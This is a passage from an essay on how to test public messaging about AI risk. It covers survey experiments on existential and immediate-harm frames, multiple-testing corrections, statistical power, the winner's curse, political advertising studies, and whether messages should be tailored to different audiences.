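Each participant in a treated group saw five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group's headlines were about AI threatening humanity, another's about its immediate harms, and a third's about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in writing style wouldn't be mistaken for differences between the frames.

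The researchers ran the first experiment in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans. They asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, and then realised that this ran several things together. A person can believe that AI is capable of causing a catastrophe and still think it very unlikely. For the second experiment, in May, with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In June they put all three kinds of question to 4,800 more Americans. The headlines about existential risk had these effects:

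| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
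| Impact of immediate harms | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The p-values in the last column give the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so about one in twenty tests of effects that don't exist will give a significant result. Hoes and Gilardi had 69 hypotheses across the three experiments and could have expected three or four significant results even if every hypothesis was wrong. They guarded against this by preregistering the hypotheses, which means recording them before collecting the data, and by adjusting the p-values upwards to allow for the number of tests. On the ten-point scale, the effect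 on AI's perceived capability of causing existential harm was significant before adjustment, with a p-value of 0.04, but not after it, when the p-value rose to 0.25.

The firmest result is that people who read headlines about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing existential harm. This result appeared in both experiments that used the five-point scale, four months apart. The size of the effect depends on the scale. A shift of 0.25 on the scale from 1 to 5 covers about 6% of its range, while a shift of 0.31 on the scale from 1 to 10 covers only about 3%. The headlines were the same, so a campaign should be careful about comparing effects from surveys with different answer formats.

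The evidence on distraction favours Hoes and Gilardi, though less decisively than their title suggests. The main evidence against them is a fall of 0.42 points in the rated impact of immediate harms, which narrowly missed significance after adjustment. If there were a real effect of that size, the larger third experiment should have found a similar fall. It found a small rise instead, and the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported p-value, runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A modest distraction effect therefore remains possible, but one as large as 0.42 points looks unlikely. In the first experiment, the headlines also made people think AI more capable of causing immediate harm.

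Critics could reply that the distraction they had in mind happens in newspapers and parliaments, where space and time are limited. Extinction could crowd out present harms there even if no individual reader cared less about them, whereas people filling in a survey can give both kinds of risk a high rating. Experiments on individual readers can't settle whether this crowding out happens, but they are evidence against the simpler claim that people who hear about extinction stop worrying about bias and job losses.

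Hoes and Gilardi also found that participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen. Like the MaxDiff ranking, this shows where people's concern already lies, not which message would change their views, so it does not show that talking about present harms is the better frame. The researchers also asked participants about supporting and signing a petition for responsible AI development, which is closer to what a campaign needs to know, but they report those results in an appendix and concentrate in the article on capability, likelihood and impact.

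The problem of multiple tests also affects experiments with far fewer hypotheses. Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes. The share of people who expected AI to put human experts out of a job rose by about 9 percentage points after they read the Doomsday packet, with a p-value of 0.032. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, multiplies each p-value by the number of outcomes, which raises this one to about 0.42. A campaign looking for a message about jobs might have been misled by the uncorrected result. Only the changes in views on safety testing and AI's impact on society remained significant after the correction.

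### When the questions repeat the message

Headlines about AI threatening humanity raised people's ratings of AI's capability to threaten humanity. The effect is real but narrow, and measuring it is close to just checking that participants had read the headlines. The problem was worse in the Observatory's surveys, because people who have just watched a video in which Elon Musk warns about AI will almost certainly think of AI when asked to list possible causes of extinction.

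A survey experiment from May 2024 shows how much the choice of question can matter. American researchers randomly assigned a national sample of about 3,000 people to read a mock news article of roughly 400 words about the risks of AI, a similar article about its benefits, or only a one-sentence definition of AI. Both articles covered health care, jobs, public safety and education. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale whether AI would be good or bad for each of these areas and for quality of life. They also rated how important it was for the federal government to regulate AI. The risk article lowered the first set of ratings by 0.80 points but raised support for regulation by only 0.21 points. The benefits article raised the first set by 0.40 points and had no detectable effect on support for regulation.

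The risk article had nearly four times as much effect on the beliefs it directly addressed as on support for the policy a campaign would want. Part of the difference may be that people already supported regulation, so their support had less room to grow. Even so, a campaign that looked only at the effect on beliefs would be far too optimistic about winning support for a law.

The researchers also ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. People in the control group had no article to read, so this rule could remove people only from the treated groups. The final analysis included 1,330 people in the control group, 829 who had read about benefits and 877 who had read about risks. The researchers may have planned a larger control group, but if the groups started out equal, each treated group lost more than a third of its people, and those who stayed were probably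 more patient readers or more interested in AI. Random assignment makes groups alike only at the moment of assignment, and dropping people for what they then do with the message can make the groups different again.

Hou and colleagues took a smaller risk of the same kind by excluding people who failed a reading test on their packet. Among people given plain-language articles, they kept 190 of the 200 who read about recommendation systems but only 162 of the 200 who read about language models. It is safer to test people's attention before they see any message, so that the same rule applies to every group.

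### One text for each frame

Campaigners who want to learn a general lesson, such as whether hope works better than fear, need to test drafts that differ only in that respect. Drafts rarely differ in only one way.

Johanna, then a master's student at Oxford, ran an experiment on this choice and published a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or one of three articles. All three explained how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. The fear article described only the risks, the hope article emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

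The fear article did most to make people see AI as an existential risk, and 9% of its readers rated the risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. The fear article also had the largest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest among readers of the hope article, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant. So the experiment doesn't establish that a hopeful appeal creates greater support for regulation, although the automatic summary posted beneath the results says it does.

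Even if a larger experiment confirmed that the hope article was best at building support for regulation, it would not show that hope was the reason. With one article per emotion, some other property of the articles might be responsible, as a commenter on the post who works with the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out. The hope article described promising ways to reduce the risk, so readers may have supported regulation because they learned that it could work, rather than because they felt hopeful. Johanna's analysis points this way, since support was higher among readers who believed regulation would be effective and those who found the article credible, and also among those who felt more fear.

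That analysis is also limited because Johanna randomly assigned the articles but not the feelings people had while reading them. People who felt afraid may already have been more worried about AI, and more supportive of regulation for that reason. To separate the effect of hope from that of information about solutions, a researcher could write four articles, two hopeful and two fearful, and include a workable policy in one of each. Johanna acknowledges the study's weaknesses, including that she "tested too many things without robust hypotheses". Her most useful result for a campaign may be that the article that raised the most alarm was not clearly the best at raising support for regulation.

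The Observatory's surveys have a similar problem. Videos raised extinction estimates by 4.8 percentage points more than articles did, which the Observatory treats as an advantage of video. But the videos it lists featured Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, and a famous speaker might have been just as effective in print.

One of the two main ways researchers deal with this is to edit a single text so that only the feature of interest changes, as Hou and colleagues did in their main experiment. One version of an article said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind the models. They compared pairs of packets of articles edited in this way and found moderate evidence of no meaningful difference on 12 of 13 outcomes, and no clear answer on the last. Because the facts and the order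 of the articles were the same, they could attribute the lack of a difference to the language itself. This offers some reassurance to campaigners who worry that a phrase such as "the AI wants" will alarm or mislead people, at least about the effect of a single reading.

Editing a few words works less well for comparing extinction with present harms, because turning an article about an AI takeover into one about job losses means changing the facts, the examples and the people affected. For frames like these, it is better to use many texts per frame and check whether the result holds across them. Hoes and Gilardi partly did this by showing each group five headlines instead of one, which makes it less likely that a single odd headline produced the result. But everyone in a group saw the same kind of headline in the same imitation of one newspaper, and the study measured the effect of the five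 headlines together, so a different five might have had a larger or smaller effect. Using more texts also requires more participants, especially to detect a small difference between two frames.

### Participants who guess the purpose

People who have just read five alarming headlines about AI may guess what the researchers are studying, and some may give the answer they think the researchers want. Psychologists call this a demand effect. Random assignment doesn't remove it, because people in a control group who have read nothing have far fewer clues. Part of the difference between the groups could therefore come from participants trying to please the researchers.

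This worry applies strongly to the Harvard survey. Its respondents had listened to a speaker who plainly wanted them to be more alarmed, and then answered the same question for the second time in one evening. The purpose is harder to guess in online experiments where each person sees only one version of a message. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, participants who read about existential risk didn't know that others were reading about bias or medical benefits. They might have guessed that the researchers expected them to become more concerned about extinction. But to help the researchers prove or disprove the distraction hypothesis, they would also have had to guess that the researchers were testing whether concern about present harms would fall, and which result the researchers hoped for. Politeness could therefore have inflated the effect on perceived existential risk, but it is a poor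 explanation for the mixed results on immediate harms.

A similar argument applies when a campaign compares two drafts. If both are plainly meant to persuade, readers of each have about the same reason to be polite, so most of the demand effect cancels out when the campaign subtracts one result from the other. Less of it cancels if one draft is much more blatant or its argument matches the survey question more closely. For example, if the question is about extinction, participants who want to help can guess the hoped-for answer more easily after reading a draft about extinction than after reading one about jobs.

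The pattern of answers also gives weak evidence that Doomsday readers were not simply trying to sound more worried about AI. Hou and colleagues found evidence of little or no change in how these readers divided responsibility for AI harms between users and developers, or in their overall expectations about AI replacing human workers. People who were only trying to sound worried might have changed those answers too. The evidence is weak because a participant could have noticed that the packet was mainly about catastrophe and safety, and adjusted only the answers on those subjects.

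A campaign can test for demand effects directly and cheaply by telling a randomly chosen half of its participants, before they read anything, that the researchers expect the message to increase support for a law. If the treatment effect is much larger in that half, participants are willing to adjust their answers to please researchers, and the result from the other half deserves suspicion. If the effect is about the same, either participants don't do this or they had all guessed the purpose already. Asking them at the end what they thought the study was about can distinguish these two explanations.

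## Whether a test can tell which frame is better

Suppose a campaign randomly assigns 1,000 people to read a draft about jobs, 1,000 to read a draft about extinction and 1,000 to a control group. The jobs draft raises support for a law by 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 9.4. The extinction draft raises it by 3 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 7.4. The difference between the two drafts is 2 points, with an interval from about −2.4 to 6.4, so the test doesn't show which draft is better.

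That conclusion does not follow, because testing whether each draft works at all does not test whether one works better than the other. The jobs draft leads by only 2 points, and the interval for that gap runs from 2.4 points in favour of the extinction draft to 6.4 points in favour of the jobs draft, so the extinction draft could easily be the better one. The control group does not affect this comparison, because the campaign subtracts the same control answers from both results.

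### How many people a comparison needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and treat a result as significant at the 5% level. A simple rule gives the number of people they need in each of two equal groups:

n ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the true difference between the groups in standard deviations. The rule follows from the standard error, the typical amount by which chance moves an estimate. If answers have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the averages of two groups of n people each has a standard error of √(2/n). An estimated difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the estimate to reach that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.8 standard errors from zero. Solving d = 2.8 × √(2/n) gives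 n = 15.7/d², which rounds to 16/d².

For a difference of 0.20 SD, the rule gives 16/0.04, or 400 people per group. For a difference of 0.05 SD, it gives 16/0.0025, or 6,400. If about half of people answer yes to a yes-or-no question, these differences are 10 and 2.5 percentage points.

The difference between two messages' effects is usually smaller than the difference between reading a message and reading none, so it takes more readers to detect. If a jobs draft has an effect of 0.20 SD, 400 readers and a control group of 400 are enough for a campaign to show that it works. If an extinction draft has an effect of 0.15 SD, showing that the jobs draft is better takes 6,400 readers of each draft.

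A campaign comparing these drafts with only 400 readers per draft would get a significant result about 11% of the time. Even a significant result would mislead, because with groups that small the measured gap has to reach about 0.14 SD to be significant, nearly three times the true gap of 0.05 SD.

Researchers can use a smaller sample if they ask people about their views or politics before showing them a message, then adjust for those answers. If the earlier answers correlate at 0.7 with the later ones, the adjustment roughly halves the sample needed, so detecting a gap of 0.05 SD takes about 3,300 people per group instead of 6,400.

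The 80% standard is for researchers who want to claim that one message beats another. A campaign that has to run one of two drafts that cost the same can choose the one that did better in the test. With 400 readers of each draft and a true gap of 0.05 SD, it would choose the better draft about three times in four. That is usefully better than a coin toss, but it isn't strong enough evidence for the campaign to tell other groups that jobs messages work better than extinction messages.

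### Why the winner looks better than it is

The more drafts a campaign tests, the more likely it is that the best result is partly luck. Suppose it tests ten drafts that each raise support by exactly 2 points, with 500 readers for each draft and a very large control group. Chance typically moves each result up or down by about 2.2 points, and the luckiest of ten results is on average about 3.4 points too high. The winning draft therefore appears to raise support by about 5.4 points, an overestimate that statisticians call the winner's curse. If the campaign tested that draft again on new people, the expected result would be 2 points.

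The usual correction is to pool the estimates towards the average. Each draft's corrected effect is

average + w × (draft's result − average), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

In this formula, τ is the standard deviation of the drafts' true effects and s is the typical size of the chance error in each result. If the drafts are all equally good, τ and w are zero, and the corrected estimate for every draft is the average, 2 points. If τ is 1 point, w is 1/(1 + 5), or one-sixth, and the winner's estimate falls from 5.4 points to 2 + (5.4 − 2)/6, or about 2.6. With 5,000 readers per draft, w would rise to two-thirds because the chance errors would be much smaller.

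Pooling changes how much the campaign should expect from the winning draft, and so whether replacing an advertisement it has already paid for is worth the money. It doesn't change which draft comes first if every draft has the same number of readers. But the campaign needs to know τ, which measures how much messages really differ, and it can't estimate τ well from ten noisy results. Experiments on many advertisements, run in the same way, give a better estimate.

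### Forty-nine presidential advertisements

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, ran such a series during the 2016 American presidential election. In each of 29 weeks between March and election day, they recruited a nationally representative sample of 1,000 or 2,000 people through the polling company YouGov. They randomly assigned each person to watch one or two campaign advertisements or a placebo advertisement for car insurance. Participants then rated the candidates on a five-point scale and said how they would vote. In total, the researchers tested 49 advertisements in 59 experiments on 34,000 people.

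The average advertisement moved opinion of its target candidate by 0.05 points on the five-point scale in the intended direction. It moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which was not significantly different from zero.

The researchers then checked whether some kinds of advertisement worked well even though the average effect was small. The table gives the difference in effect on candidate ratings, with 95% intervals calculated from the reported standard errors.

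| What differed | Comparison | Difference in effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Attack rather than promotion | −0.02 | −0.11 to +0.07 |
| Sender | Outside group rather than candidate's campaign | −0.01 | −0.10 to +0.07 |
| Context | Battleground state rather than other state | −0.01 | −0.07 to +0.06 |
| Context | General election rather than primary | +0.12 | −0.01 to +0.25 |
| Receiver | Democrats rather than Republicans | +0.04 | −0.03 to +0.10 |
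| Receiver | Independents rather than Republicans | +0.02 | −0.08 to +0.12 |

None of these differences is significant. Advertisements that the researchers tested in several weeks worked about equally well each time. The clearest exception was that Democrats responded more to pro-Democratic advertisements (0.11 points) than to pro-Republican ones (−0.03). Republicans showed no such pattern, with effects of 0.04 and 0.05.

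These results are good evidence that no broad type of advertisement had a large effect, but weaker evidence that all types had the same effect. Attack advertisements could have been 0.11 points less effective than promotional ones or 0.07 points more effective, and either difference would be bigger than the average effect of 0.05.

Coppock and colleagues also estimate that the true effects had a standard deviation, τ, of 0.07 points across experiments. This figure excludes sampling noise, which caused much of the scatter in the 59 estimates. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between −0.09 and +0.19, and about a quarter are below zero. Because τ doesn't measure how widely people's answers varied, dividing the average effect by it would not convert that effect into standard deviation units.

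The estimate of 0.07 is uncertain. The researchers could not rule out that every experiment had the same true effect, either on candidate ratings (p = 0.09) or on vote choice (p = 0.07). When they divided participants by party and by whether they lived in a battleground state, the estimated standard deviation for candidate ratings rose to 0.15, and a test rejected equal effects (p = 0.0002). They therefore claim that the differences are small, without claiming that there are none.

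Their results also show how chance findings can lead to a theory. A few of the 59 estimates were significant and very large, including one of nearly −0.5 points in early May and one of more than +0.5 in October. If journals had published only the significant results, readers would have seen one advertisement that backfired badly and another that worked very well, and theorists could have attributed the contrast to the advertisements' content or timing. Among 59 similar experiments, the two results look much more like chance. A campaign that tests one jobs message and one extinction message has no such series to compare its results with.

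### What campaigns learned from their own tests

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) used a larger collection of experiments to estimate the differences between advertisements more precisely. It analysed 146 experiments, covering 617 video advertisements and about half a million people, that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had commissioned from the testing company Swayable. The collection included every experiment of this type that Swayable ran in the 2018 and 2020 elections, so campaigns could not have withheld their failures or their best discoveries.

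| Elections | Average number of people per advertisement | Average effect on vote choice | Standard deviation of true effects (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 479 | 2.3 points | 1.4 points (0.9 to 2.0) |
| 2020, below presidential level | 348 | 1.2 points | 0.5 points (0 to 0.9) |
| 2020, presidential | 717 | 0.8 points | 0.3 points (0.1 to 0.5) |

The differences between advertisements are tiny in absolute terms. In the 2020 presidential race, an advertisement one standard deviation better than average moved vote choice by about a third of a percentage point more than the average one did. But the average advertisement moved it by only 0.85 points, so the better one was about 40% more effective. If the survey effects carried over in full, the average advertisement would win 8,500 votes per million viewers and the better one 11,900. Effects outside a survey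 are probably much smaller. If both effects were a tenth as large, the better advertisement would win only 340 more votes per million viewers, but that would still be 40% more for the same money.

The two studies are therefore easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck stressed that all the effects were small, while Hewitt and colleagues, who included Coppock, stressed that the variation was about half the size of the average effect. In the 2016 experiments, the estimated variation was larger than the average effect. The absolute difference matters for deciding whether advertising can transform public opinion, while the difference relative to the average effect matters to someone who has already decided to buy a million views and only has to choose what to show.

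Knowing that advertisements differ is much easier than knowing which ones are better. By the 16/d² rule, and without adjusting for people's earlier answers, confirming a gap of a third of a point between two presidential advertisements would take about 350,000 people for each, and Swayable used about 700. Hewitt and colleagues could estimate the variation without identifying the good ones, because they had hundreds of advertisements and could test whether the results varied more than chance would explain.

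If theory could predict which advertisements work best, campaigns could skip testing. The researchers had assistants label each advertisement for features that academics and consultants think important, such as a positive or negative tone, an appeal to anger or enthusiasm, new facts, or an ordinary person as the speaker. They then checked whether these features were associated with larger effects. In 38 of 39 checks, the direction or statistical significance of the result changed from one set of elections to another. The exception was "pushiness", meaning how forcefully an advertisement tells viewers what to think. Pushier advertisements improved candidates' ratings more in both sets of 2020 elections, but they didn't consistently have a larger effect on vote choice. This is a weak basis for advice, especially since pushiness was one of the features the assistants agreed on least.

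These checks compare advertisements that may have differed in many ways besides tone, so they can't show what would happen if a campaign changed only the tone. They do suggest that a lesson from one contest, such as "use anger", may not hold in the next. A campaign on AI risk should be similarly careful with a lesson such as "lead with jobs" if the experiment behind it, however good, took place before a wave of lay-offs or an AI system's attack on another company.

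Testing can still pay for itself. Hewitt and colleagues simulated campaigns with media budgets from $500,000 to $5 million, using an estimate that untested advertising wins one vote per $200. If advertisements varied in persuasiveness as much as those in the archive, these campaigns would win the most votes by spending about 10–13% of their budgets on making and testing alternatives. They would do best to spend nothing on testing if advertisements hardly varied. Larger campaigns gained more from testing because they could show the advertisement that tested best to more people.

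The simulations assume that effects shrink in the same proportion for every advertisement once it leaves the survey. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has properly tested this. For example, people might skip an advertisement that persuades those who have to watch it. The researchers offer some evidence that rankings aren't pure luck, since policy advertisements that did better in one survey experiment tended to do better when other researchers tested them again six months later.

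### Which studies could rank AI risk frames

Experiments on AI risk frames have used far fewer people than are needed to compare similar messages. The table shows the smallest true gap between two frames that each design would detect 80% of the time, calculated by applying the 16/d² rule in reverse. The calculation assumes equal group sizes and no adjustment for earlier answers.

| Study | People per group | Smallest gap in SD units | Same gap on a yes-or-no question |
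|---|---|---|---|
| Social Change Lab's plan, if 1,600 people covered both countries | 100 | 0.40 | 20 points |
| The same plan, if each country had 1,600 people | 200 | 0.28 | 14 points |
| Johanna's experiment on hope and fear | 300 | 0.23 | 12 points |
| Social Change Lab's British trial, if it used eight groups | 430 | 0.19 | 10 points |
| Hoes and Gilardi, third experiment | 1,200 | 0.12 | 6 points |
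| A study able to detect a gap of 0.05 SD | 6,400 | 0.05 | 2.5 points |

The first two rows come from the Manifund proposal, in which Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 people for experiments in Britain and the United States, each with eight conditions. A design of that size could detect a frame that worked extremely well or did serious harm, but it had little chance of ranking eight moderately good frames correctly.

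The British trial that followed was larger and scored each frame on an index where the best frame gets 100. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports scores of 100 for environmental harms, 58 for job losses, 38 for harms to relationships and 14 for extinction. This wide spread may show only relative differences. If environmental harms raised willingness to act by 10 points and extinction by 1.4, the scores would be 100 and 14, but they would be the same if the effects were 1 point and 0.14. The first gap would matter to almost any campaign, while a trial of this size couldn't detect the second.

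Chance alone could also produce a sizeable gap between first and last place. If the trial divided its 3,467 participants equally among eight frames that all worked equally well, the best and worst would still differ by about 7 percentage points on average on a yes-or-no question. The gap between environmental harms and extinction may be much larger than that, so the British ranking need not be due to luck. To find out, a campaign would need the gap in the original units with its confidence interval, preferably after pooling. The order of job losses and relationships is more doubtful because they are closer together.

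Trippenbach and colleagues needed far fewer people for the Seismic ranking because everyone compared many messages, but they didn't measure changes of view.

Some AI risk frames could be much more persuasive than others. The archive of campaign tests covers only advertisements for and against candidates, and many voters already had opinions of those candidates, especially in the presidential race. People have thought less about AI, so a message may change their views more. Chen and colleagues' video about college fees raised support for a policy by about 13 points. If one AI frame had that effect and another had none, 400 people per group would be more than enough to detect the difference. But the effects of two competent drafts that ask for the same law will probably differ by less than that, and the existing experiments would often miss the difference.

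Ranking frames, rather than two particular drafts, also requires many texts. The largest standard deviation in message effects that Hewitt and colleagues estimate is about 0.03 SD units. If drafts within the same AI frame vary that much, and researchers test one draft from each of two equally good frames, the drafts' true effects will typically differ by about 0.04 SD. Recruiting more people doesn't remove this difference, because it comes from the choice of drafts. To detect a gap of 0.05 SD between the frames, researchers could write 20 texts for each frame and recruit about 8,700 readers per frame. Each text would need only about 440 readers, roughly as many as Swayable's clients used for an advertisement, but the whole comparison would take more than 17,000 people.

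## Whether different groups need different messages

A campaign that can't tell which of two frames works better across a whole country may still suspect that one suits liberals and the other conservatives. Acting on that suspicion is tailoring, which means giving different audiences different messages because the campaign expects each to respond best to its own. Polls seem to support the idea, since groups often disagree widely, but a gap in opinion is a poor guide to how people respond to a message. Suppose a campaign randomly assigns half the liberals and half the conservatives in a survey to read its draft about jobs, then asks everyone about a law on AI:

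| Group | Support without the draft | Support after reading it | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 65% | 68% | 3 points |
| Conservatives | 45% | 48% | 3 points |

Support for the law differs by 20 points between the groups, but the draft moved it by 3 points in both. A campaign that surveyed only people who had read the draft would find support of 68% and 48%, and could easily conclude that conservatives needed a different message.

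Now suppose the draft had raised support by 5 points among liberals and 1 point among conservatives. Researchers call real variation of this kind heterogeneity. It would be a reason to spend the advertising budget on liberals. It would not be a reason to show conservatives the extinction draft, which might do even worse with them. To justify tailoring, the campaign would have to test both drafts in both groups and find that the better draft for one is the worse draft for the other:

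| Group | Effect of the jobs draft | Effect of the extinction draft |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 3 points | 2 points |
| Conservatives | 2 points | 3 points |

If the groups are the same size, showing everyone the same draft raises support by 2.5 points on average, whichever draft the campaign picks. Showing each group the draft that works better for it raises support by 3 points. Tailoring therefore adds only half a point, which has to justify the cost of a second advertisement and the data needed to tell the groups apart.

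In this example, each draft's effect differs by at most one point between the groups. A political scientist could fairly say both groups respond to each draft in much the same way, and a campaign manager could fairly say tailoring gains 20% more supporters. Some of the disagreement about tailoring comes from people treating these two claims as contradictory.

### The case that people respond alike

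Alexander Coppock, one of the political scientists who tested the 49 presidential advertisements, argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that people who meet a fact or an argument move a little in the direction it supports, whatever they thought before, and that opposing groups move by about the same amount. The gap between the groups therefore stays about the same.

In a 2021 draft of the book, Coppock separates a strong and a weak version of this hypothesis. The strong version is that an argument has exactly the same effect on everyone. He concedes that one large experiment could refute this, and that his own experiments occasionally do. An effect of 3 points among Democrats and 5 among Republicans would be a real difference, but in his view such differences rarely matter politically. The weak version is that arguments don't cause backlash (or "backfire"), where one group moves in the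 intended direction and another moves the opposite way.

His evidence comes from 23 survey experiments on subjects including the minimum wage, gun control, immigration, free trade and drone strikes. He ran some with collaborators, repeated others on new participants and reanalysed the rest. A typical op-ed, video or summary of research moved opinion by about 5 percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation.

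Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby tested a 1,000-word op-ed in *The Wall Street Journal* in which the Republican senator Rand Paul proposed replacing the American tax code with a flat tax of 14.5%. They randomly assigned people to read it or to read nothing, then asked everyone how strongly they favoured a flat tax on a scale from 1 to 7. They ran the experiment with workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and again with policy professionals such as congressional staff, lawyers and journalists. The last column gives the difference between the parties with its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported standard errors.

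| Participants | Effect on Republicans | Effect on Democrats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 860 Mechanical Turk workers | +1.13 | +0.54 | 0.59 (0.10 to 1.08) |
| 518 policy professionals | +0.52 | +0.29 | 0.23 (−0.40 to 0.86) |

All four averages moved towards the flat tax, which Coppock calls clear evidence of persuasion in parallel. This is good evidence against backlash, but weaker evidence that the two parties respond equally. Among the Mechanical Turk workers, the op-ed had twice as much effect on Republicans, and chance would not easily produce a difference that large. Republicans also liked the flat tax more to begin with, so the op-ed left the parties further apart even though it moved both in the same direction. It may have moved Republicans more because it identified Paul as a Republican. Coppock thinks the arguments accounted for most of the effect, but the experiment did not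 include a version of the op-ed that left out Paul's party.

The evidence on backlash is firmer. The belief that arguments backfire owes much to a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed evidence, and each side reported becoming more convinced of its view. But asking people how their views have changed invites response substitution, as it did with Alabama voters and Roy Moore. Coppock and Andrew Guess redesigned the study and ran it with 682 people, measuring their views directly as well as asking about change. Coppock reports that with the stronger design, people on both sides move towards the evidence they see. He also cites Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood, who randomly assigned people to read more than fifty corrections of false claims and found no case of backlash.

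Campaigners may believe in backlash because they notice anger more easily than persuasion. In a 2019 draft of the book, Coppock imagines a progressive whose uncle argues for a border wall over Thanksgiving dinner. Compared with the uncle staying at home, the argument lowers the progressive's rating of the uncle from 90 out of 100 to 8 and of the wall from 2 to 1, but raises the rating of other spending on border security from 20 to 25. The uncle seems to have failed badly, even though he has increased support for border spending. Coppock attributes the small drop in support for the wall to a group cue, meaning information about which groups hold which position. The argument makes the wall look more like something that people such as the uncle want.

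The numbers are imaginary, but the distinction helps in interpreting tests of AI messages. When conservatives in a focus group use their dials to give a low rating to a technology executive's warning, they may be rating the executive, and their concern about AI could be rising.

### What his critics said

In 2023, five political scientists discussed Coppock's book in an online chat, which he published as *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023). He hosted the chat but did not take part in the discussion, so his side has to come from the book, where he had anticipated several of their objections.

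Coppock leaves group cues out of his hypothesis because he accepts that they can divide people. For example, when voters learn that Republicans in Congress support a bill, support usually rises among Republicans and falls among Democrats. John Sides asked how often arguments reach people without such cues, and Eunji Kim thought most political messages now contain them. Sides also pointed out that the parties have moved apart on many issues over the years, which is hard to reconcile with everyone responding alike.

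Coppock illustrates the difference with two issues. Between 2001 and 2019, support for same-sex marriage rose in all 25 groups that the Pew Research Center tracked, from white evangelicals to people with no religion. On abortion, Democrats and Republicans held almost identical average views in the 1970s and 1980s and have since moved in opposite directions. Coppock suggests that the public may have heard more arguments about marriage and more polarising group cues about abortion, though he adds that people may instead have switched parties to match their views. Another critic, Andrew Little, noted that opinion could also diverge if each party's supporters heard different information. The long-run trends therefore don't refute Coppock's claim about arguments, but they show that it is of little use for predicting opinion on an issue once the parties have taken sides.

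Sides also asked whether persuasion is still parallel if one party moves two or three times as far as the other, as happened with the Mechanical Turk workers. Coppock answers in the draft that comparisons of size depend on the scale. Support for same-sex marriage rose more among Democrats in percentage points (28, against 16 among Republicans), but more among Republicans in relative terms (76%, against 65% among Democrats). This is a fair reason not to build a psychological theory on such comparisons. The answer is less useful to a campaign, which wants to know how many supporters it gains for each thousand people it reaches. On that measure, a 28-point rise is 280 supporters and a 16-point rise is 160.

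Diana Mutz and James Druckman raised the objection most relevant to tailoring. Mutz observed that information may be new to some people and familiar to others, or may concern a side of the policy that only some of them care about. Druckman said the book doesn't explore messages aimed at particular audiences. An experiment that tests one op-ed on members of two parties can show whether both groups respond to it, but not whether a different op-ed would have worked better for one of them.

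### Whether the speaker has to resemble the listener

A campaign can also keep its argument and change who delivers it. *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) combined eight experiments with 6,139 people. In six, canvassers went door to door to talk about transgender rights, immigration or abortion. In the other two, Democrats and Republicans spoke to each other by video call. Pairings were random or nearly random, so the researchers could compare conversations between people of the same race, gender or age with conversations between people who differed.

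The researchers also surveyed academics and campaign practitioners, 80% of whom expected canvassers to be more persuasive with voters of their own race. But sharing a race made almost no difference in the experiments. It changed the effect of a conversation by 0.007 SD (95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to +0.06), while the canvassers' average effect was about 0.10 SD.

The top of that interval is more than half the average effect, so matching could help a little. But Broockman and colleagues calculated that matching would have to add about 0.10 SD to be worth a campaign's money, and their results for race and for gender both exclude an advantage that large.

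Other results are much less certain. Canvassers and voters shared all three of race, gender and age in only 5% of cases. Among voters of colour, the estimated effect of sharing a race was −0.013 SD, with a standard error of 0.087 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.18 to +0.16. That range is compatible with matching either more than doubling the average effect or eliminating it.

Broockman and colleagues also didn't examine shared political ideology, the match that a campaign on AI risk would be most likely to try. The conversations in their experiments were often about something unrelated to the trait the speakers shared. A conservative warning other conservatives about AI might persuade them by signaling what people in their group think, which a match on age or gender would rarely do on this subject.

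### The case for tailoring

In 2022, Ben Tappin and colleagues tested whether a campaign gains anything by choosing advertisements to suit the viewer. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, they worked in two stages:

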